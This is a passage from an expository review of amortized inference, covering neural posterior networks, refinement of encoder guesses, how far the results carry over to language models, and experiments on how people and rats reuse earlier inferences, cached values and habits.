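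Computing uncertainty from the locations alone would remove this error. But Young recommends this only when one known process generates all the data. If the process varies from task to task, a network that left out the measured values would lose information that can help identify it.

### Training that gets stuck

Even a network with enough capacity, suitable data and a sound design may not learn the right mapping. In *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) traced one such failure in networks whose first part condenses a dataset into a summary and whose second part turns that summary into a posterior.

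A network with two weights shows how training can stall. The first part multiplies the input $x$ by $a$, the second multiplies the result by $b$, and the correct output is $x$, so any weights with $ab=1$ are perfect. Training changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the squared error:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}(abx-x)^2=2b(ab-1)x^2,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}(abx-x)^2=2a(ab-1)x^2$$

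If both weights are close to zero, both derivatives are too, even though the output is almost entirely wrong. The first part gets little training signal because the second barely uses its output, and the second gets little because that output carries almost no information. In a large network, this can happen for some unknown quantities while training goes well for the others. Random variation between training batches can then hide the weak signal.

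Olischläger and colleagues added a second training target, which trains part of the summary to predict the unknown quantities directly. In the example, this would train $ax$ to match $x$, so $a$ would receive a signal even with $b$ at zero. They tested the idea on networks that received ten observations and inferred up to 64 unknown quantities. For two of the three kinds of data, exact formulas gave the posterior, and ordinary training left some quantities unlearned even with 100,000 simulated datasets. The extra target fixed this without changing the summary network. For the third kind, which had more extreme values, ordinary training eventually succeeded but needed more simulations and steps.

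The method also helped on three of four more realistic problems. One was to infer 17 properties of a gravitational lens, a mass that bends light from a more distant object. The correlation between the summary and the combination of properties it captured worst was 0.61 or 0.73 under ordinary training, depending on the second part of the network, and at least 0.87 with the extra target. On the fourth problem, about mice exchanging gut bacteria, the extra target brought no consistent improvement. The researchers attributed the poor results there to the architecture of one summary network.

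### Refining the answer to one query

All these remedies change the network before it meets a new query. A hybrid method instead treats the network's answer as a first guess and improves it for the query at hand:

1. The encoder reads the query and outputs the settings of a bell curve, $\lambda_0$.
2. The algorithm draws a sample from that curve and uses the prior and likelihood to estimate which change in the settings would raise the ELBO.
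3. It takes a small step in that direction, $\lambda_{i+1}=\lambda_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\lambda_i}\text{ELBO}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. It repeats the last two steps a fixed number of times and uses the final curve as its answer.

The simplest version trains the encoder to make a good first guess. Semi-amortized variational autoencoders, which Kim, Wiseman and colleagues introduced in 2018, train it to make guesses that lead to good answers after refinement. Marino and colleagues' iterative method replaces the fixed update formula with a learned one.

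In *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019) refined the encoder's first guess for each image in about ten steps during training. On photographs of house numbers, this raised the average log probability that the trained model assigned to a new image from −2,203 to −2,074 nats. Their own method also kept the intermediate guesses and averaged the importance weights of samples from all of them, which raised the figure to −2,060. On handwritten characters, ordinary refinement gained only 0.2 nats, and refinement made little difference after the early part of training. These figures measure the quality of the trained model, so they show the amortization gap only indirectly. Still, the gain was large where the encoder's first guess left the most to improve.

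Refinement takes extra computation on every query because each step evaluates the model again, and training through the whole sequence of steps also takes memory for each one. Any fault in the model that supplies the ELBO also carries over to the refined answer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a search started from the sparse autoencoder's guess reached the same answer as a search started from zero, because both used the same faulty dictionary. Starting from the guess saved some time for one type of autoencoder and very little for the others.

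Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, avoid repeated steps by adapting the encoder's parameters to each query. They train an ordinary encoder with parameters $\phi$ and freeze it. A second network takes the query $x$ and outputs an adjustment $h(x)$, and the encoder runs once with parameters $\phi+h(x)$. The best possible version of this system is at least as good as the original encoder, since the second network could output zero for every query, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

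Their cleanest test had two hidden quantities, three noisy observations and a decoder fixed to the true process, so any error came from inference. The adapted encoder gave more accurate posteriors and a smaller amortization gap, and it matched ordinary encoders with substantially more parameters. This test reused the training examples, so it could not show whether the adjustments work on new queries. However, the ELBO also improved on new images in standard datasets. The method requires training, storing and running a second network. Because that network learns its adjustments from the training queries, it has no special protection against combinations missing from them.

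### How far the results carry over to language models

As in the drilling example, a bigger network helps with errors caused by limited capacity but not with gaps in coverage. These networks can also have two other problems that size alone may not fix. One is that queries with different answers produce identical summaries, in which case the summary has to change. The other is inadequate training, which is the cause if a network of the same size succeeds when given an extra training target.

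Any of these problems could occur in a language model, which also uses one set of parameters for many queries and learns by reducing average error. But the sizes of the gaps measured here are a poor guide to their sizes in language models, which have billions of parameters and train on far more varied data. The smallest encoder that Pollastro and colleagues tested had 20 parameters, and most of the image networks were trained on tens of thousands of small pictures. An encoder that overfits 50,000 pictures of clothing is little evidence about whether a larger language model will generalize worse. Language models also use attention, which lets them draw on individual pieces of the input instead of one average. Young considers it an open question whether attention would preserve the information that averaging loses.

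The failure on unseen combinations is the most likely to carry over, because extra capacity did nothing to fix it. It is also hard to measure in language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text. They tested their methods on the internal states of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, by classifying texts with the recovered concepts. Searching separately for each state gave 95.8% accuracy, against 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. But the texts contained familiar combinations, and the test compared two ways of reading the model's states, not the quality of the model's own inferences.

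Refinement carries over only partly to language models that reason in writing. The image networks used the ELBO to determine the direction of each step, but for many questions a language model has no comparable score, although it can check a computer program by running it.

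## Experiments on how people reuse earlier inferences

Experimenters look for reuse in people's answers and response times, because they can't freeze part of a person's brain or swap it for a larger one, as they can with a neural network. Some ask two related questions and check whether the first answer affects the second. Others give people many problems of one type and check whether this changes how they solve problems of another type.

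### The bribed officers

Gershman and Goodman tested reuse with a story about a small military hierarchy. A general commands two officers, one of whom commands two juniors, and an enemy is trying to bribe them all. The general defects with probability 0.5. Everyone else defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal. In each of six questions, participants learned what some of the officers had done, guessed whether another had defected and rated their confidence on a slider. The researchers converted each guess and rating into a probability. Averaged over participants, these probabilities correlated closely with the correct ones (r = 0.92).

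The experiment turned on two of the questions. The simple one asked about the middle officer with two juniors, given what both juniors had done. The complex one asked about the general, given what the same juniors and the other middle officer had done. Anyone who has already answered the simple question can reuse the answer. Suppose the other middle officer has defected, and let $m$ be a person's estimate that the first middle officer has defected. Then:

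$$a=0.7m+0.3(1-m),\qquad P(\text{general defected})=\frac{0.7a}{0.7a+0.3(1-a)}$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the general has defected, judged from the juniors alone, and the second formula adds the evidence from the other middle officer. If both juniors have defected, the correct value of $m$ is 0.84, and the probability that the general has defected is 0.80. Someone who had estimated 0.6 for the middle officer would get 0.73 for the general.

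Gershman and Goodman recruited 146 people online. Half saw the simple question before the complex one, and half saw it after. The researchers put each person's simple answer into the calculation and compared the result with that person's complex answer. The correlation was 0.28 when the simple question came first and −0.11, indistinguishable from zero, when it came last. A control question had the same structure as the complex one, but no other question supplied part of its answer. The simple answers did not predict answers to the control question in either group.

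A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variation in people's answers, and with 73 people the true value could plausibly lie between 0.05 and 0.48. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is somewhat stronger, since a standard test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.02. The correlation could be weak even if people reused their earlier answers perfectly. In the example above, raising the simple answer from 0.6 to 0.95 moves the complex answer by only ten percentage points, and careless use of the slider could easily hide a difference of that size.

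The reason order should matter is less obvious. People who get the complex question first might work out the middle officer's behavior while answering it, and could reuse that result later. Gershman and Goodman conjecture that there are several ways to reach the complex answer, and that people tend to reason through the middle officer's behavior only if they have already inferred it.

In Gershman and Goodman's second experiment, 134 people pressed a key for "defect" or "loyal" as fast as they could. Among the 103 who chose the more probable answer to the complex question, the speed advantage on that question over the control question was larger when the simple question had come first (p < 0.05). Practice could explain part of this difference if the complex question came later in the group that saw the simple question first, but the paper labels the complex question inconsistently. One label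 puts it sixth in that group and third in the other group, and the second label puts it fifth in both.

Skills that people practice for much longer also provide evidence that they get faster by storing results. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, describes how children learning to add rely on counting, so their response time grows with the smaller of the two numbers. By age ten they can recall some sums from memory, and their response times depend much less on the numbers. Similarly, people recognizing rotated objects at first take longer the further the object is from its usual orientation, but this effect fades with practice. These cases involve repeated problems, so they show that people memorize answers, whereas the officer experiment tested whether people can use a stored answer as part of a new one.

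### What carries over from one question to the next

The officers' story gave people all the probabilities they needed. In everyday questions, people have to think of the possibilities themselves, as in the earlier example of objects beginning with C, where mentioning a chair raises their estimates and mentioning a canoe lowers them.

Dasgupta explains this effect with a sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one object and proposes another at random. It moves to the new object if that object is more probable, and only sometimes if it is less probable. In a room with a table, a toothbrush is more probable than a canoe but less probable than a chair. If the proposal is a toothbrush, a search that starts from "canoe" moves to it and leaves the objects beginning with C, while a search that starts from "chair" often stays there and counts the chair again. After a few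 steps, the first search's estimate is too low and the second's is too high, but after many steps the two estimates agree.

In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) used this effect to look for reuse of earlier inferences. They asked 84 online participants to imagine that a friend was looking at a photo and had named one object in it, such as a table. Participants had 20 seconds to estimate the chance that the photo also showed an object beginning with C. The question gave either no examples, typical examples (chair, computer, curtain) or atypical ones (cannon, cow, canoe). Participants then answered a second question, about objects beginning with C or R, that never included examples.

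Atypical examples in the first question lowered answers to the second by a little over half a standard deviation. Typical examples raised answers to the first question but had no detectable effect on the second. Because the examples were randomly assigned, differences in what people know about rooms can't explain the carry-over. Those differences could explain the correlation of 0.55 between people's answers to the two questions, since someone who thinks that objects beginning with C are common should give high answers to both.

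Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish two ways people could be reusing their earlier work. In sample reuse, people keep all the objects they thought of and add new ones. In summary reuse, they keep only the final estimate for C and add an estimate for R to it. Distracting people during the first question should show which one they use, if distraction makes them think of fewer objects. Say someone normally thinks of 20 objects for each question, but only 5 for the first question when distracted. With sample reuse, the old objects then make up a fifth of the total for the second question instead of half, so the carry-over should shrink. With summary reuse, it should grow, because an estimate based on 5 objects depends more on the examples that started the search, and all of that error passes into the second answer.

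In a second experiment, 80 people had to remember a string of digits during either the first or the second question. In some trials the second question didn't include the first one's letter, so the earlier estimate wasn't useful. The table gives the average carry-over in standard deviations.

| | Digits during first question | Digits during second question |
|---|---|---|
| Second question includes the first ("C", then "C or R") | 0.80 | 0.56 |
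| Second question does not ("C", then "T or R") | 0.42 | Not above zero |

The carry-over was largest when people were distracted during the first question and could reuse their answer. This supports summary reuse only modestly, because Dasgupta and colleagues did not report directly testing whether 0.80 was reliably larger than 0.56. This time typical examples carried over as well. The effect of atypical examples was weaker than before and passed the usual 5% threshold only in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in only one direction. None of the separate effects for unrelated letters was statistically significant.

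In the same experiment, when people had to hold the digits in mind during the second question, they remembered them better if that question included the letter from the first. This also supports reuse, because people would have less work to do if they reused their earlier estimate.

In *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues reported three similar experiments and reached the same conclusions, including that the carry-over appears only when the questions are related. Gershman and Goodman also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent replication of their earlier work. The participants were online workers who earned about 50 cents plus small bonuses for answering on time. People may reuse answers less when they have more time and more at stake.

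### Learning which number to ignore

Reusing a single estimate can't explain why people make opposite mistakes in different settings. Suppose a disease affects one person in a hundred, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease is only about 8%. Someone who ignores the disease's prior probability, or base rate, would say 90%, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

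In other experiments, people give too little weight to the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism. Suppose one bag contains 70% red balls and another 30%, the rest being blue, and someone picks a bag by tossing a coin. They draw a ball twelve times, putting it back each time, and get eight reds and four blues. The probability that they picked the mostly red bag is 97%. Someone who gave each draw half its proper weight in log-odds would estimate 84%.

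In their 2020 theory of learning to infer, Dasgupta, Gershman and two colleagues attribute both mistakes to one limited recognition model. If the theory is right, people, like the two drilling offices, will come to neglect whichever number usually matters less. Dasgupta's simulations reproduced many earlier findings of both mistakes, including how the bias changes with the amount of evidence and the design of the experiment. The researchers knew these findings when they built the model, so the better test is whether changing people's experience changes their mistakes.

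Gershman describes an experiment in which two groups practiced on different kinds of problems. One group worked through many problems in which the evidence was highly informative and the base rates were not. They learned to largely ignore the base rates, and made mistakes on later problems where base rates were highly informative. The other group practiced on problems with informative base rates and weak evidence, and then made mistakes when the evidence was strong. The two groups gave different answers to identical test problems only because they had practiced on different problems.

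The result does not show whether people learned a general mapping from problems to answers, as the theory proposes, or stopped looking at a number that had rarely mattered. Either way, they answered new problems with a rule that suited old ones. But a habit of ignoring the number should be easier to correct, because people who could still combine the two numbers would only need a reminder to look at both.

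The theory could also explain belief bias, in which people reason better about believable material. Gershman cites a 2017 study by Cohen and colleagues, who asked people to interpret medical tests. People's answers were further from Bayes' rule when the stated figures were implausible, such as 80% of healthy people testing positive or half of all people having pneumonia. Bayes' rule works equally well with any figures, but a limited mapping would be more accurate on figures like those people have often encountered.

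A simpler explanation is that people did not believe the figures. Suppose the problem states that half of all patients have pneumonia, and a test with the same accuracy as the one above comes back positive. The correct answer from those figures is 90%. Someone who thought that 5% of patients have pneumonia would answer 32%, even after applying Bayes' rule perfectly. Belief bias is therefore weaker evidence for amortized inference than the training experiment, where different histories changed the answers to the same problems.

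### Incoherence without stored answers

People's probability judgments can contradict each other even if nobody stores anything. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases, starting afresh for each question. Because a few cases are weak evidence, people then adjust the result toward 50%. If $S$ of $N$ cases fit the description, the estimate is:

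$$\hat{P}=\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

The adjustment comes from a prior over the probability. It has the same effect as adding $\beta$ imaginary cases on each side, so a larger $\beta$ pulls the estimate closer to 50%.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the model with a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts. Suppose a player remembers a single throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off its stick. With $\beta=1$, the player's probability estimates are 2/3 for a hit, 2/3 for a hit that knocks the coconut off, and 1/3 for a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. All three estimates use the same memory, so the contradiction comes entirely from the adjustment. The adjustment is still sensible, because one successful throw is weak evidence that every throw will succeed.

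The model can also produce the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Zhu and colleagues allow for the possibility that people draw fewer cases when they have to check two conditions. Suppose someone's underlying probability is 20% for frost and 18% for frost and ice. With $\beta=1$, their average estimate is 25% for frost if they draw ten cases, and 29% for frost and ice if they draw four.

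To test the Bayesian sampler, Zhu and colleagues asked students at the University of Warwick about the weather on a random day in England. They mainly compared it with a model in which people misread some of the cases they remember, for example by counting a dry day as a wet one. The two models make the same average predictions for most questions but differ on conditional ones, such as how probable frost is if the weather is icy. The Bayesian sampler explained average answers better for 40 of 59 students in the first experiment and 52 of 84 in the second. It also explained individual answers better on the assumption that people draw no more than 17 cases per question. On the assumption that they can draw many more, the misreading model did about as well in the first experiment and better in the second.

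Neither of these models stores answers, so the comparison did not test caching. Zhu and colleagues also shuffled the questions, which would have made any carry-over from one question to the next look like random variation.

### Which findings separate the accounts

The Bayesian sampler and the reuse of earlier inferences make different predictions for some findings and not for others.

| Finding | Expected if people sample afresh and adjust? | Expected if people reuse earlier inferences? |
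|---|---|---|
| Judgments that break the rules of probability | Yes | Yes |
| Rating "A and B" as more probable than A | Yes | Not from reuse alone |
| Examples in one question change the answer to the next | No | Yes |
| Faster answers after a related, simpler question | No | Yes |
| Different practice leads to different answers to the same problem | No | Yes |

Incoherent judgments alone are therefore not evidence of caching. The training experiment is harder to explain with the Bayesian sampler. An adjustment toward 50% works the same way on every problem, so it would not make one group neglect base rates and the other neglect evidence.

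A more elaborate sampler could explain some of the carry-over. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model does not produce order effects, and suggest that people's samples are related to one another, as when someone listing animals names several similar ones in a row. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) develops this idea. If the search for the second answer began where the first search ended, the examples in the first question could affect the second answer even if people stored no estimate. Dasgupta and colleagues argue against this explanation using one comparison from the digit experiment, with a few dozen people. They argue that a different starting point would not have shortened the second search, so it can't explain why people remembered the digits better when they could reuse their answer.

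People may well do both. Zhu and colleagues treat reuse as a possible extension of their model, and use the evidence for summary reuse to explain why people commit the conjunction fallacy even more often when they choose which of two events is more probable than when they estimate each one. If people compared both events using the same imagined cases, they could not make this mistake, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. If they keep only summaries, they have to imagine new cases for each event, which makes the mistake possible. Dasgupta suggests another combination, in which a learned mapping supplies the starting point for sampling, similar to hybrid machine learning methods that refine a network's first guess.

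Quantum probability models explain order effects in another way. They use mathematics from quantum physics but don't assume that the brain relies on quantum processes. In these models, answering one question can change a person's state of mind before the next, so the order of the questions affects the answers. Gershman thinks order effects in opinion surveys may be related to reuse, but he notes that quantum probability models offer an alternative explanation for some of them.

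Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2025) present the Quantum Sequential Sampler, a model of how people judge probabilities, in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*. They compared it with the Bayesian sampler and the misreading model on what they describe as the largest dataset of probability judgments so far. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, made fewer probabilistic errors. The quantum model captured this trend best, although it had limitations. The comparison weakens the case for the Bayesian sampler as the main explanation of incoherent judgments, but it did not include a model with caching, so it does not show how much reuse contributes.

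The officer and scene experiments also cover only a narrow kind of reuse, in which people carry a number from one question to another within a few minutes. *Analogy making as amortised model construction* (Nagy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to reuse over years. In its example, a child gets a first email account and hears that the password is like a key. The child already knows that only the right key opens a door, that a thief could use it, and that lending it lets someone else in. All of this applies to the password, so the child doesn't have to work it out again. The analogy can also mislead, because a password doesn't need to be turned like a key. Nagy and colleagues formalize this process as a partial mapping between the situations and actions in one problem and those in another. The framework is theoretical, and testing it would require checking whether people who reason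 by analogy carry over the old solution's mistakes along with its shortcuts.

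## Experiments on habits and cached values in human and animal choice

People and animals can also store estimates of how good an action is, called cached values, and use them without recomputing the action's consequences. Amortization then affects goals, because an agent that acts on cached values may keep working for something it no longer wants.

### Learning a value and calculating one

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) gives the example of choosing a route home from work. The usual route has worked before and takes no thought, but it is wrong on a day when the driver has promised to stop at a shop. Planning a new route on a mental map takes more effort but gets the driver to the shop. Researchers call choice from cached values "model-free", because it needs no model of what leads to what, and they call planning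 "model-based".

A cached value $Q$ normally changes only when the agent takes the action and sees the result. The simplest rule is:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If an action has a cached value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.4 and the action earns a reward of 1, the value rises to 0.7. A second reward of 1 would raise it to 0.82. For actions that lead to reward only after several steps, the rule in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, an earlier paper by Kool and colleagues, adds the cached value of the next action to the immediate reward.

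Planning estimates the same quantity, expected future reward, from a model of consequences. For an action $a$ that earns nothing itself but leads to one of several states $s$, where the agent will choose again, the calculation is:

$$Q(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s,a')$$

If the action leads 70% of the time to a state whose best option is worth 0.5, and otherwise to one whose best option is worth 0.7, its planned value is 0.56. When the agent learns that an option has become worthless, the planned value changes at once, but the cached value stays the same until the agent tries the action again.

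Cached values therefore take many trials to learn but little time to use, while planning needs fewer trials but more time for each decision. Kool and colleagues describe Dyna, a method that combines the two. When idle, the agent uses its model to simulate experiences and trains its cached values on them. This closely matches amortized inference as defined earlier, since a slow calculation trains a fast mapping. The cached values can still go out of date between simulations, and any mistakes in the model carry over to them.

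### Food the rat no longer wants

The classic test for reliance on stored responses is outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and returns the rat to the lever. The lever usually delivers no food during the test, so the rat can't learn from the test itself that pressing produces food it doesn't want.

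According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats adapt to the change with little or no difficulty, but overtrained rats carry on as before. The update rule can explain why overtrained rats persist. Eating in another cage doesn't involve pressing the lever, so it leaves the cached value of pressing unchanged. Unrewarded presses during the test lower that value, but they lower it equally for rats that still want the food and rats that don't, which is why experimenters compare the two groups.

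An overtrained rat can thus refuse food in a bowl and then press a lever for the same food. Someone who had watched only the training would say that the rat presses to get food, and would expect it to stop when full. That prediction is right after moderate training and wrong after long training, even though hungry rats press the lever in both cases. Watching an animal get what it wants under familiar conditions therefore doesn't show whether it would stop if it wanted something else.

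This is a coverage problem like the one in the drilling example. If the rat was always hungry during training, it never learned what pressing is worth when it is full, and more of the same training can't teach it. However, the test doesn't show exactly what the rat has stored. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review, describes the common view that a habit links a stimulus directly to a response. Such a link would also survive devaluation, but it needn't include any estimate of value.

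Kool and colleagues discuss two explanations for why long training has this effect. In the first, the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Cached values become more certain with experience, while limited computation always leaves some uncertainty in planning. In the second, the brain compares what it would gain by planning with the reward it could otherwise earn in that time. Under both explanations, relying on habit makes sense while conditions stay the same.

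### Trying to create habits in people

Human habits can resemble the rats' behavior. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor, perhaps thinking about research, who heads for the door he has used for years even though he knows it is closed for renovations, then notices his mistake and corrects himself. On their account, the familiar surroundings triggered the old route, and deliberate control took over when that route failed.

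Producing such habits in people in a laboratory has been surprisingly hard. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts, whereas many experiments with overtrained rats have succeeded. An earlier human study had found that people became insensitive to devaluation after extensive training, but several teams failed to replicate this result. People might need far more practice than an experiment normally provides, or they might keep thinking about their choices because they know someone is testing them.

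Two later studies had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) trained people with a phone game during their daily lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, as in rats. But more engaged participants were more likely to stay goal-directed, despite practicing more and earning more rewards, so repetition alone does not determine who forms a habit.

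*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses within a session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment. In another, mildly penalizing wrong answers reduced exclusions to about 30% but made the effect of overtraining slightly less reliable. They had not yet tested whether the task predicts people's habits in everyday life. The evidence that overtraining produces habits is still much stronger for rats than for people.

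### The two-step task

Researchers have also looked for cached values in ordinary learning, without overtraining. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 adults play a game of 201 rounds. Each round began with a choice between two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. The player then chose between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning.

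The informative rounds are those in which a player reaches the unusual screen and wins. Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one, and every option and symbol has a value of 0.5. The player chooses A, lands on blue and wins. With a learning rate of 0.4, the winning blue option rises to 0.7. The two ways of valuing the symbols now disagree:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
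|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value, reinforced directly by the reward | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| Planning | 0.56 | 0.64 | B |
| 61% cached, 39% planned | 0.65 | 0.55 | A |

The cached value of A rises because the reward followed that choice. A planner switches to B, since B is the better way to get back to the blue screen.

Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies. Players tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but this tendency depended on whether the choice had been followed by its usual second screen. A model that combined the two strategies explained the choices better than either strategy alone. The weights in the last row of the table are medians across players.

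Kool and colleagues point out that planning hardly increases earnings in this game. In simulations, agents that planned more did not earn more, and among 197 people the correlation between planning and earnings was only 0.10. They therefore designed a version with two different starting screens that lead to the same pair of second screens. A planner that finds a large reward after starting from one screen will look for it from the other as well, but an agent that caches separate values for each starting screen has to learn where the reward is from each one. Until then, it may choose a second screen when starting from one screen and avoid it when starting from the other. This is context-bound inconsistency in choice, since the starting screen does not affect the reward on either second screen.

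In the new version, people who planned more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.55 among 184 players. People planned more in rounds where the researchers multiplied the rewards by five, but the same increase had no effect in the original game, where planning doesn't help. People therefore seem to compute more when doing so brings more reward. They also need spare mental capacity to plan. In an experiment by Otto and colleagues that Kool and colleagues review, people who had to hold two numbers in memory showed almost no planning.

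### Caching or confusion about the game

All these estimates assume that players understand the game. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, showed that a planner with a mistaken model can look as if it uses cached values. One of their simulated planners learned quickly after usual transitions, with a learning rate of 0.8, and slowly after rare ones, with a rate of 0.2. In the example above, a win on the usual screen would put A ahead of B by 0.16, while a win on the unusual screen would put B ahead by only 0.04. Averaged over both cases, a reward makes the planner more likely to repeat its choice, which is the sign of caching. The standard analysis classified this planner as a mixture of planning and caching.

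They also gave people a story that explained the rules, including why the unusual transitions happened. One version involved magic carpets and the other spaceships.

| Experiment | People | Median weight on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 |
| Replication by Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 |
| Magic carpet story | 21 | 0.76 |
| Spaceship story | 24 | 0.79 |

In a plain-language account called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare describe how they set out to study habits but got odd results, which convinced them that participants had misunderstood the task. When they rewrote the instructions, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared. In their full study, published in 2020, they concluded that people mostly plan in this task.

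Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the experiment in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations* and reached a milder conclusion. Better instructions strengthened planning, but a reward still made people more likely to repeat their first choice. This effect grew when conditions helped people link what they saw to a fixed response. Confusion alone is a less natural explanation for that increase.

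It is also unclear whether the game measures habits like those seen in rats. Habits should grow with practice, but *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training on the game did not shift the balance much. In an exploratory analysis, the phone study found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behavior rather than with habits. The two-step task therefore gives some evidence that people use cached values, but its weights are a poor estimate of how much everyday behavior is habitual.

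### Reusing pieces of plans

People can also store part of a plan. Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015, *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*) studied this with a game in which players moved between six locations, gaining or losing points with each move. Players had to plan three to five moves to get the highest total. Most moves changed the score only slightly, but three cost 70 points and one earned 140 (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015, *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*).

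Players broke the problem into pieces, usually ending each piece with the 140-point move, and reused sequences they had used before. This reduced computation by nearly as much as possible. But players settled on different sequences depending on their early experience with the game, so two people facing the same problem could choose different routes.

Players often scored only slightly below the best possible total. From one starting point, the best five-move route used the 140-point move twice and lost 210 points on its other three moves, for a total of 70. Players most often chose a route worth 60, the second best available. Stored sequences only partly explained this choice, because players also tended to stop considering a route once it involved a large loss, and the best route began with one.

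Stored action sequences also make results from the two-step task harder to interpret. If a player treats the first and second choices as one unit, a reward strengthens the whole unit, so the player seems to be using a cached value for the first choice. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) tested the two explanations against each other and found evidence that people use both cached values and stored sequences.

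A plan can also end in a cached value. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, found that people plan a few steps ahead and then use a stored estimate for everything after that:

$$Q(a)\approx r_1+r_2+\dots+r_k+V_{\text{cached}}(s_k)$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the rewards expected over the next $k$ steps, and $V_{\text{cached}}(s_k)$ is the stored value of the state reached after those steps. Under time pressure, people planned fewer steps. A driver might plan the route as far as the highway and rely on the usual travel time from there. By planning further ahead, the driver would discover a traffic jam on the highway, but would still rely on a stored estimate for the rest of the trip.

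### Choosing the goal by habit

Cushman and Morris reversed this arrangement in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015). They proposed that habit can select a goal and planning can then work out how to reach it, and they found people doing this in a task with a sequence of choices. The process has two steps:

1. In the current context, pick the goal $g$ with the highest cached value.
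2. Use a model of consequences to find the actions most likely to achieve $g$.

Taking a goal from memory saves a great deal of computation. An agent with 20 possible goals and ten ways of reaching each would have to compare 200 plans to find the best one, but only ten once the goal is set.

The risk is that the second step doesn't include checking whether the goal is still worth having. Suppose someone who always goes for coffee after lunch finds the usual café closed. They look at a map, compare the distances and lines at three other cafés, and soon have a coffee. They planned well, but they might have had too much coffee already that day. With more time to think, they would choose a better café, but they wouldn't change their mind about the coffee unless they spent some of that time reconsidering the goal.

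Blocking someone's route to a goal and seeing whether they find another route tests only how they choose their means. To test how they choose the goal, experimenters must change its value, as they do in devaluation experiments. The two tests can have different results for the same person, because someone can plan flexibly while pursuing an outdated goal.

### Acting with limited memory

Habits can also save memory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lai and Gershman's theory of policy compression starts from the idea that a policy takes more memory the more its actions depend on the situation. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* (2021) defines this complexity, in bits, as:

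$$I(S;A)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes that action overall. An agent that behaves the same way in every situation has a complexity of zero.

If memory is limited, the policy that earns the most reward has a simple form, which *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (2024) applies to choices made by mice:

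$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The number $\beta$ is larger when the agent has more memory. The factor $P(a)$ makes the agent favor actions it takes often, even in situations where they bring no reward.

Suppose turning left earns a reward in 80% of situations and turning right earns the same reward in the other 20%. Solving the equation gives the best policy for each amount of memory:

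| Memory in bits | Errors when left is correct | Errors when right is correct | Rewarded choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 44% | 90% |
| 0.44 | 1.0% | 21% | 95% |
| 0.72 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With about a third of the memory needed for perfect choices, the agent is almost always right in the common situation and wrong nearly half the time in the rare one. A limited recognition model makes the same compromise between common and rare queries. This compromise also predicts perseveration, the repetition of an action where it no longer fits. A rat that has nearly always been hungry at the lever would gain little from using memory to distinguish hunger from fullness.

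This error can persist even when the agent has learned exactly what each action is worth. More memory would fix it, whereas correcting an outdated cached value requires new experience or fresh planning.

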